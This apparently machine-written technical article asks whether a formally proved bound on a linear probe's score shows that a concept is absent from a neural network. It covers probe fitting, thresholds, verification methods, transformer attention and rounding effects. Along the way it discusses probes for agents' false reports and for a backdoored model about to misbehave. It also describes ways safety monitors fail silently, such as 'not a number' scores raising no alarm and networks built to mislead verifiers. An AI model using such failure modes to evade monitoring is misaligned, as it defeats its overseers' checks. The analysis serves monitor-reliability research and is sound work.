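# Whether bounding a linear probe's output certifies that a concept is absent

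## What is a linear probe, and what can it mean for a concept to be absent?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers attach to the inside of a neural network. It computes a weighted sum of numbers that the network produces partway through processing an input, and classifies a concept (such as a part of speech, a harmful request or a lie) as present when the sum is high enough. Formal verification means proving that a program, or here a network, behaves in a certain way on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. It can be used to prove that a probe's sum stays low on every input in the set. Whether this shows that the concept is absent on those inputs depends on how well the probe tracks the concept and on what "absent" means, since the word can refer to at least four different claims.

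### Activations and concepts

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The activation, h(x), is the vector that a chosen layer produces for an input x. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector per token at every layer, so building a probe for it requires choosing a token position as well as a layer.

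Here, a concept is a property that someone can label, with z = 1 where it is present and z = 0 where it is not. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, stresses that the labels come from a second dataset, which may be unrelated to the task the network learned. The property may belong to the input (for example, that a prompt asks how to make a weapon) or to what the model does with that input. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes input properties, future behaviour, properties of a completed output and causal states inside the model, and holds that a result about one of these targets applies to another only under a further assumption.

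How much rests on the labels is easy to see in a recent case. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, ran nine language models as agents on simulated email, shopping and payment tasks, under pressures such as a notice from a supposed superior. A judge model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. A run counted as "falsification" when the agent made an explicit claim that the record contradicted. That is a label for misleading reports, and Zhang and colleagues say plainly that it does not concern intent. A probe fitted to it is at best a probe for misleading reports, even if everyone calls it a deception probe. (The activations, incidentally, came from a different model, which read transcripts of the agents' runs.)

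### Fitting a probe and setting a threshold

The probe's output is its score, s(x) = w·h(x) + b, where w is a fixed list of weights, one per entry of the activation h(x), and b is a fixed offset. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. A cruder method, which needs no optimisation but can work surprisingly well, sets w to the average activation of examples that have the concept minus the average activation of those that lack it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. With the resulting direction, they could identify,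 almost without error, the prompts on which a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave.

A simple example is a layer that produces only two numbers. Three training inputs with the concept have activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3); three without it have (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The class means are (3, 2) and (1, 1). Their difference gives w = (2, 1), and an offset of b = −5.5 puts a score of zero halfway between them. The inputs with the concept score 1.5, 0.5 and 5.5, and those without it score −2.5, −3.5 and −1.5. With a threshold of 0, the probe reports the concept at any score of 0 or more, which classifies all six inputs correctly.

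The probe separates new inputs less cleanly. Suppose it gives scores of 5.1, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6, 1.9, 1.1, 0.7, 0.2, −0.8 and −2.9 to ten new inputs with the concept, and 0.9, −0.4, −1.1, −1.6, −2.0, −2.3, −2.8, −3.1, −3.5 and −4.2 to ten without it. A miss is an input with the concept that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is an input without the concept that scores at or above it.

| Threshold | Misses (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) |
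|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 7 |

The miss rate is the probability that s(X) falls below the threshold given that X has the concept, for inputs X drawn from a stated distribution. At a threshold of 0, it is 20% in this sample. Some papers report a different number under a similar name. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses γ, the probability that an input has the property and the classifier misses it, which here would be 2 in 20, or 10%. For a rare concept, γ can be tiny even when the probe misses nearly every input that has the concept.

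In practice, engineers mostly set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) measure the false-alarm rate r of each candidate threshold on n labelled calibration examples, and keep the threshold that raises the most alarms while n/(n+1)·r + 1/(n+1) stays within the limit. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, if later inputs come from the same distribution. Gao sets a stricter requirement of 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is under 5%, and calculates that this takes at least 59 independent examples without the concept.

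None of this controls the miss rate, which depends on the false-alarm rate one chooses to allow. The falsification probe of Zhang and colleagues missed 81.1% of the 37 falsifying runs when they allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 43.2% at 2%, and none at 5%. The threshold can also be set to avoid misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) did this for classifiers that screen prompts for toxicity, setting a pessimistic threshold at the lowest score that any harmful prompt in the evaluation set received. Compared with a balanced threshold, this raised the share of harmful prompts caught by a classifier built on the language model BERT from 86% to 100%, but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 93% to 63%. The 100% is guaranteed by construction, but only for the hundred harmful prompts used to set the threshold.

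### Why bound a probe at all

A verifier, the software that searches for such proofs, needs a formula. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in the usual way: given a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that marks an output as unsafe, decide whether any input satisfies both. These conditions are easy to write for image classifiers. The input condition might be that no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 0.01, and the unsafe output might be any top label other than "stop sign". Nobody knows how to write "this prompt has a harmful purpose" or "this answer is deceptive" in that form, and Kezins and colleagues give this as their reason for verifying activations rather than text. A probe offers a substitute condition, "the score reaches the threshold". This is a single linear inequality, which a verifier can handle, although the layers beneath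 the probe may still make the proof hard.

Using a classifier to stand in for a concept predates work on language-model safety. Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that a driving network developed by Audi would never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not express "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels, so they trained a classifier on late-layer activations to represent that condition.

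Any such proof covers a region, which is a set of inputs or a set of activations. Cheng and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value that each unit of the layer took on the training data and used the resulting box as the region. They proposed a monitor that would warn whenever an activation fell outside the box during operation. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the activations of known harmful prompts and asked whether every point inside scored above the threshold. The argument for absence requires the opposite inequality, that s(x) stays below the threshold for every x in the region. From here on, "proved bound" refers to a proved inequality of this second kind.

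### Four meanings of absence

The simplest claim is *absence from the input*, meaning that z(x) = 0 for every x in the region. For example, no prompt in the region asks for a weapon. If the concept is a behaviour, the corresponding claim is about outputs, for example that no input in the region leads the model to make a false report. These are normally the claims an operator cares about, and neither involves activations.

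*Absence of information* is a claim about the activation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should be understood as an estimate of mutual information,

I(Z; h(X)) = H(Z) − H(Z | h(X)),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h(X)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information is absent when the difference is zero, that is, when no activation changes the odds that the concept is present. Mutual information belongs to a distribution of inputs. It makes no sense to ask it of a single activation, and if every input in the distribution lacks the concept then H(Z) is already zero and the information vanishes trivially, whatever the network computes.

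One of the two claims can be true and the other false when a network discards information. Cheng and colleagues tried to build a classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers of the Audi network, and its accuracy was close to chance even though the cars were in the pictures. They suspected that the network had discarded the cars as irrelevant to its steering output, which is plausible, but a failed classifier cannot establish it. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. If H_q is the probe's average log loss (the penalty, in bits, for giving the correct label a low probability), then I(Z; h(X)) ≥ H(Z) − H_q. A probe's performance can therefore show that information is present, but not that it is absent. Belinkov quotes early studies that took low probe accuracy as a sign that a network does not represent the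 property, an inference that Barez and colleagues now list among the inappropriate uses of probing.

In language models, information about a concept is almost never absent. An activation cannot hold more information about the concept than the input does, since the network computes the activation from the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard models with smooth components, randomly initialised and trained by gradient descent, two different prompts give different last-token activations with probability one, so the activation also holds no less. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. With unlimited computation, one could therefore recover the prompt from the activation and determine the concept from the prompt, so whenever z depends only on the prompt and varies at all,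 the mutual information takes its maximum value, H(Z). One exception is quantization (rounding numbers to a few allowed values), which can merge activations. Distinct activations can also lie too close together for any realistic decoder to separate, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) proposes the margins between them as one measure of how invertible a model is in practice.

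That suggests a claim about decoders, meaning functions that predict the label from the activation. *Unreadability* by a class V of decoders says that none of them predicts the label better than a constant guess. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the formal version. Let H_V(Z | h(X)) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves when it sees the activation, and H_V(Z) the lowest that it achieves without seeing it. The usable information, or V-information, is

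I_V(h(X) → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h(X)),

and the concept is unreadable by V when this is zero. If V contains every possible predictor, the quantity is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise it can be much smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which carry full information about the sender's plans and are useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. The definition suits probes, because, as *Conditional probing* (2021) points out, linear models and ordinary feed-forward networks both qualify as classes V.

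A concept can be hidden from a linear probe without encryption. Suppose the activation is (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), all equally likely, and the concept is present when the two signs agree. The activation determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit. But the mean activation is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present, and the best logistic regression can do is set its weights to zero and guess 50%, so its V-information is zero. A decoder that multiplies the two numbers gets every case right. Even a linear probe can get three of the four cases right if it is scored by accuracy instead of log loss. Whether a concept is unreadable therefore depends on the class of decoders and the measure of success. If one class can't read it by a given measure, neither can any smaller class that still contains every constant guess, but a larger class may be able to.

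The last claim is *non-use*, which concerns the computation after the probed layer. Write g for the rest of the network, so that the output is g(h(x)), and let T be an edit that changes only what the activation carries about the concept. The concept is unused in the region if g(T(h(x))) = g(h(x)) for every x in it. Whether anyone can construct such a T is a hard question, but non-use is clearly different from the other three claims. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so a concept can be readable but unused. In the sign example, a later layer can multiply the two numbers and act on the result, so the output can depend on a concept that logistic regression cannot read at all. A model may also act on a concept that the input lacks. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and the model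 refuses because its later layers respond to "kill" as they would to a threat. The refusal then depends on a representation of harmful intent, even though the request contains no such intent.

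## How is a bound on a probe's output proved, and for which networks?

To bound a probe's score, we remove the layers above the probed layer and attach the probe's weights w and offset b as a final layer with a single unit. The resulting network maps an input x to one number, the score s(x). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) represents a network as a graph, with separate nodes for affine operations (weighted sums plus a constant) and activation functions such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The probe is one more affine node, so a verifier that can bound the original network's outputs can bound the score without modification.

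The cut is unnecessary with auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for any intermediate node of a network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) builds on this library. So does α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the main methods bound a score. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. The probed layer has two units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The probe's score is s = h1 + h2 − 2.5, and the threshold is 0.

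### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every number through the network. For a layer of weighted sums y = Wx + b, the upper limit is

u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Swapping u_x and l_x gives the lower limit. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2], and s is at most 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. This bound is above the threshold, so it doesn't prove that s stays below the threshold.

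The limit of 1.5 is valid, but no input reaches it, because h1 equals 2 only when x2 is 1 and h2 equals 2 only when x2 is −1. Intervals contain no information about this dependence, and the resulting looseness compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with intervals at some intermediate layers of networks with 256 units per layer. The final bounds were still correct, but they moved by less than a millionth in a two-layer network, by up to about 6 in four-layer networks, and by nearly 800 in a six-layer network.

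### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each unit by a linear function of its inputs instead of by two constants, so that shared inputs can cancel. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both units gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

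The x2 terms cancel, and the score is at most 0.5. This is a better limit than 1.5, but it still proves nothing.

CROWN repeats this substitution backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. A refinement, α-CROWN, also tunes the lines that bound each ReLU from below. Those lines affect an upper limit on the score only when a ReLU enters with a negative weight. Both weights are positive here, so α-CROWN would also give a limit of 0.5. Interval and relaxation methods are sound, meaning they never prove a false bound, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true one.

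### Splitting on each ReLU

A complete method always reaches the right answer, given enough time. It relies on a ReLU being linear on each side of zero, so a ReLU needs no relaxation once its input is restricted to one side. Branch-and-bound splits the region by the sign of one ReLU's input, recomputes the bounds in each part, and splits again wherever they are still too loose.

In the example, if x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 is zero and relaxing h2 alone is enough. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the verifier has to split on h2 too.

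| Part of the region | h1 + h2 | Upper limit on s |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | −0.5 |

The parts cover the whole region, so s ≤ −0.5 everywhere, which proves that s stays below 0. The bound of −0.5 is also the tightest possible, since every input with x1 = 1 scores exactly −0.5.

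Mixed-integer programming reaches the same result with a binary variable δ for each ReLU, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ) then force h to equal ReLU(z). If δ can be any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints combine into the relaxation line above. The exact method is therefore stronger only because it requires each δ to be 0 or 1.

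Exact verification can be slow because k undecided ReLUs can produce 2^k combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Special structure sometimes makes it easier. The example's score adds ReLUs with positive weights, so it is convex, and a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. Computing the score at the four corners would have been enough to find its maximum. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this property to build test cases with known answers. These cases can still be hard for general-purpose verifiers because such verifiers bound each ReLU separately.

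### What the region contains

For images and sensor readings, the region is usually a box around one input x0, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. This box is also called a ball of radius ε, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so verifiers for language models let each coordinate of the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens, change by up to ε.

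Nearly every point in such a ball corresponds to no text. A ball would need to be fairly large to include even one alternative wording, and current radii are far too small. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked this for BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. The closest two of its 30,522 token embeddings are 0.030 apart in the coordinate where they differ most, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper's radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the smallest distance and 1–2% of the median. A proof over such a ball therefore covers one real sentence and perturbations that someone with direct access to the embeddings could make.

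Zhang, Huang and colleagues also built regions that enclose five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them, up to 3,500 times wider than their small balls. For both attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer, they checked whether they could prove that the head's most-attended token stays the same throughout a region. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens.) Nearly every check succeeded over the small balls, but over the paraphrase regions the success rate fell to 43–57% for one head and 0–57% for the other.

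A region can also be a list of prompts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof over 1,280 declared prompts for a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The circuit is in a model of GPT-2's size, with changes including the removal of normalization and the replacement of selected attention heads with short programs. Proving a bound on a probe's output over such a list only requires computing the probe's score for each prompt.

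The last option is to draw the region directly in activation space, as Cheng and colleagues did for the driving network and Kezins and colleagues for prompt classifiers. For a linear probe, no verifier is then necessary. If each activation coordinate h_i lies within r_i of a centre c_i, the largest score is exactly

w·c + b + Σ|w_i|·r_i.

This works for a network of any size because the calculation doesn't involve the network. For the same reason, the maximum can occur at an activation that no input produces. In the example, the box that contains every reachable activation has centre (1, 1) and half-widths of 1, and the formula gives a maximum of 1.5 at (2, 2), which no input produces. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes such activations from reachable ones, which it defines as those that some input in the chosen domain produces. A smaller activation box might give a proved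 bound, but applying that bound to inputs requires network verification to prove that every input in the region produces an activation inside the box.

### Why attention is hard

The methods above were built for ReLU networks, but most interest in probes concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. At each token, an attention head takes the dot product of a query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Queries and keys both vary with the input, so the network multiplies unknown quantities by each other, and this operation stays nonlinear even after fixing which ReLUs are on.

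The standard response is to bound each product by a plane. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], then q·k ≤ q − k + 1 and q·k ≤ k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1, so the bound k − q + 1 is exact, while q − k + 1 gives a useless 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the reverse is true. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two planes by writing their minimum with a ReLU, for which good relaxations already exist. This tightened the bounds on most of 1,400 verification tasks, but the ten models were sentiment classifiers and the compact TinyBERT. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

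*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds one attention head's output along a fixed vector, which can be a probe's weight vector. Each head in a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so for a probe on that stream, the method bounds how much one head can contribute to the score. Even with the softmax, computing the exact worst case takes only polynomial time if the query is fixed. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with two tokens. It becomes tractable again when each token may only change to one of a listed set of substitutes.

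For the hard case, Ataei gives an approximate bound whose worst-case error shrinks roughly with the square of the radius. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small (a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters), the bounds were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

This is still far from a proof that covers every step from prompt to probe. Ataei varies the normalized vectors that enter the head, not the prompt's embeddings. Adding separate bounds for many heads would also have the same problem as intervals, because different heads can reach their maxima on different inputs.

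### Proofs on GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* goes further into pretrained models than these other efforts, but its certificates concern attention, not probes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues ask whether a head's most-attended token stays the same throughout a ball, whether chosen tokens keep a minimum share of the attention, and how spread out the attention can become.

One method describes a set of possible vectors by polynomials in shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The query–key products then remain exact polynomials, and common terms can cancel. The method also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From the intervals alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first exceeds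 it by at least 0.2.

The table gives the share of cases in which they certified that the most-attended token stays the same. The attack column gives the share in which a search found no counterexample, which is the most any sound method could certify. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | No counterexample from attacks | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
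| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 0.0% |

These experiments are small. The inputs were eight tokens long. The layer 2 figures come from a single input, and the figures for GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) come from three inputs, which took about 45 minutes each.

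In the same paper, Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified that GPT-2 small's top next token stays the same, through all twelve layers, for 92% of 50 inputs at a radius of 0.001 and for 40% at 0.002. This result is mathematically much closer to a bound on a probe. GPT-2 chooses its next token by comparing scores, and it computes each score by multiplying a fixed weight vector by the final activation. The difference between two scores is a linear readout of that activation, as a probe's score is. Replacing the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors with a probe's weights would give a bound on the probe's output.

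It would not be a complete proof, however. Beyond layer 0, the method replaces the earlier layers with their linear approximation at the original input and adds an allowance for the error. For the proof to be sound, the allowance must cover the largest error anywhere in the ball. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that error from a few dozen sampled points at most and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, attacks found counterexamples to two of the next-token certificates for GPT-2. They raised the factor to 2 and found no further failures in 450 checks on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is reasonable engineering, but a factor chosen to remove the known counterexamples can't rule out others. They also derive an allowance that needs no sampling, but it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one on a four-layer test model, and the published certification rates don't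 use it.

The results for layer 0, which needs no sampled allowance, also have a problem. For the share of attention on chosen tokens in GPT-2 small, the reported certification rate at a radius of 0.001 is 95.4%, but only 89.0% of cases survived the attacks. At 0.005, the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. A single counterexample refutes a certificate, so some of these certificates are false unless the two rates count different cases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues present the higher certification rate as an advantage of their method. The layer 0 results for the most-attended token don't have this conflict.

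### A direct proof about a probe

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) proves bounds for a harm classifier attached to a language model, which is close to the purpose of many probes. The classifier is linear and reads token embeddings one at a time, updating an internal state by multiplying the old state by a matrix A at each step. If the absolute values in each row of A sum to less than 1, the uncertainty about the state stays bounded however long the text is. A training penalty that encourages this condition raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59% on a set of toxic comments. The theorem applies only to this toy classifier, and the paper's results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) are empirical.

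In the jailbreak tests, a simple logistic regression on the average of a prompt's token embeddings did at least as well as the purpose-built classifier. This probe is also easy to certify, although Thapliyal argues that the classifier still has an advantage in formal certification, which "no probe-based approach provides". If each coordinate of every embedding moves by at most δ, so does each coordinate of the average. The score therefore rises by at most δ·Σ|w_i|, and some perturbation raises it by exactly that amount. If the original score plus this amount is below the threshold, the score is proved to stay below the threshold under all such perturbations.

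The proof is short because the probe reads the embeddings directly, with no layers in between. Deployed probes usually read activations from much deeper layers of much larger models. The three models in the next measurements have 4 to 8 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as GPT-2 medium.

### From exact arithmetic to deployed scores

The proofs so far treat weights, activations and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The rounding depends on the number format and on the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together), which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The score that a monitor compares with its threshold therefore differs slightly from the s(x) in the proof.

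Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, attached to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri fitted each probe under one setting, then ran it at three batch sizes and in up to three formats (32-bit floating point and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16). In bfloat16, the coarsest format, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed across all the comparisons, and none of 201,960 changed when the model ran in 32-bit and only the batch size varied. The verdicts that changed were for examples whose scores were already very close to the threshold.

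A proved bound can still guarantee a negative score despite such noise if it leaves enough margin. An error of Δh in the activation changes the score by at most the length of w times the length of Δh. In the two-input example, w has length √2 and no activation is longer than 2, so a 1% error changes the score by less than 0.03. With a proved maximum of −0.5, the score stays below zero, but a proved maximum of −0.01 would not guarantee that. A strict guarantee for the deployed system would also need a proved limit on the rounding error, since 1% is only a typical value.

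Gemma-3-4B in float16 produced numbers too large for the format, and every activation became "not a number" at three of the four depths Khatri recorded. Khatri excluded these runs, but the same failure would be dangerous in a live monitor. Under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, testing whether "not a number" is at or above a threshold returns false, so the monitor would raise no alarm, whatever the prompt.

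Verifiers have rounding errors and bugs. Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on problems whose answers they knew by construction and found an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance issues. Ataei's method addresses the numerical issues by adding an explicit allowance for rounding to each certificate.

For probes that read a model's own output as it writes, rounding can also change the text. In bfloat16, two runs with different batch sizes had produced different tokens by the twentieth generated token in 25% of cases, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched. A margin for rounding does not help when the tokens differ, because the probe is reading different text, which may lie outside the region the proof covered.

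## What does the proved inequality imply, and what premise does it lack?

The activations that a linear classifier accepts form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat plane, as Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, point out. A proved bound places every activation from the region on the other side. That is a fact about the network's geometry. Reaching absence from the input takes one more premise:

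- Premise: every input in the region that has the concept scores at or above the threshold.
- Bound: every input in the region scores below the threshold.
- Conclusion: no input in the region has the concept.

The argument is valid. Its premise is the completeness of the probe on the region, and nothing in the proof of the bound supports it. False alarms do no harm here, because the argument never uses the claim that a high score means the concept is present. (The second line has a condition of its own if it is to cover a deployed system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations, and with them misled every verifier they tested.)

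If the bound holds, no input in the region reaches the threshold. The completeness premise, that every input in the region with the concept reaches the threshold, is then true exactly when the conclusion is true and no input there has the concept. Assuming completeness on exactly that region therefore assumes the conclusion. No one can support the premise by finding inputs in the region that have the concept and score high, because the bound rules them out. Any input with the concept found there would refute the premise.

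The premise has to come from a wider set of inputs, such as all the prompts that users might send. Let m be the lowest score of any input in the wider set that has the concept, and M the highest score in the region. If M is less than m, the concept is absent from the region. A verifier supplies M, or an upper limit on it. Finding m requires labels that show which inputs have the concept. The pessimistic threshold of Kezins and colleagues was an estimate of m from a hundred harmful prompts. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a LessWrong essay, raises the same difficulty for any search for deception inside a model: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?"

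### Two bounded scores

The premise can fail badly, as the two-input network from the previous section shows. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and its units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Branch-and-bound proved that the probe's output, s = h1 + h2 − 2.5, never exceeds −0.5. Suppose the concept is "x2 is positive". The concept is present in half of the input square, but with a threshold of 0 the probe never detects it.

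The table also includes a second score, s′ = h1 − h2 − 2.5.

| Input (x1, x2) | Concept | Activation (h1, h2) | s | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | present | (1, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | absent | (0, 1) | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | present | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | absent | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| (−0.8, 0.5) | present | (0, 0) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| (−0.8, −0.5) | absent | (0, 0) | −2.5 | −2.5 |

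Reversing the sign of x2 swaps h1 and h2, which leaves their sum unchanged, so s contains no information about the concept. But the difference h1 − h2 has the same sign as x2 except where both units are zero, which happens only when x1 ≤ −|x2|, a quarter of the square. On the other three quarters, a different linear probe could recover the concept from the same activations without error.

Bounding a probe's score doesn't show that the concept is absent, even when the probe reads the right direction. The second score, s′, reads that direction and is also bounded. Since h1 is at most 2 and h2 is at least 0, interval bounds prove that s′ never exceeds −0.5. Yet outside that same quarter, s′ is above −2.5 when x2 is positive and below −2.5 when x2 is negative. If inputs are uniform on the half of the square where x1 is positive, s′ carries one bit about the concept, which is all the information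 the concept contains.

If a score has a finite maximum, subtracting a large enough number from the offset b, such as 1,000, pushes every score below the threshold. This changes no comparison between inputs and removes no information. A bound on the score is therefore evidence that the concept is absent only if there is a good reason for placing the threshold where it is.

The inference is valid with a better threshold. When x1 is positive, s′ is above −2.5 for every input with the concept, so a threshold of −2.5 makes the probe complete on that half of the square. In the smaller box where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −1 and −0.2, s′ never exceeds −2.9. Together, the bound and completeness prove that the concept is absent from the box. But algebra could establish completeness only because the concept is a formula in the inputs, and having such a formula makes the probe unnecessary.

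### From a low score to statistical independence

If absence means that the activation carries no information about the concept, the bound is the weakest of four easily confused properties. A constant score is stronger, and an observer can learn nothing about the concept from it. Linear guardedness is stronger still, and means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. The strongest is statistical independence, which means that the activation has the same distribution whether or not the concept is present, so no predictor of any kind can use it.

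A score below the threshold need not be constant, since s′ ranges from −4.5 to −0.5 over the square. The later steps fail as well, even when the score is constant. If x1 is fixed at 0.5 and x2 is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the activation is (0.5 + x2, 0.5 − x2), and s equals −1.5 for every input. With "x2 is positive" as the concept, the mean activation is (0.75, 0.25) when the concept is present and (0.25, 0.75) when it is absent. A probe with weights (1, −1) separates the two groups perfectly, because a constant s constrains the activation along only one direction.

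A probe's output can also be constant for a reason unrelated to the inputs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that if someone edits activations to achieve linear guardedness and then fits a new logistic-regression probe on the same data, the new probe is constant by construction. Its weights are zero, and its score is the log-odds of the concept in that data. If 10% of the examples have the concept, the score is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, for every input. A verifier would quickly prove that this score stays below 0, over any region and for a network of any size, but the probe would miss every example that has the concept.

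Linear guardedness does not imply independence either. *LEACE* (2023) proves that it holds exactly when the mean activation is the same with and without the concept. If x1 stays at 0.5 and the concept becomes "x2 is more than 0.25 away from zero", both means are (0.5, 0.5), so no linear probe can beat a constant guess in log loss. The activation still determines the concept, which is present exactly when h1 and h2 differ by more than 0.5.

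A very mild nonlinearity can recover such a concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged as in the earlier sign example, where logistic regression could not predict the concept. An ordinary four-class softmax classifier, which chooses the highest of four linear scores, can predict the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the concept. A linear output layer, such as the one a language model uses to score its next token, can therefore recover a linearly erased concept when it chooses among more than two classes. Researchers had assumed that it could not, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of that assumption for two classes.

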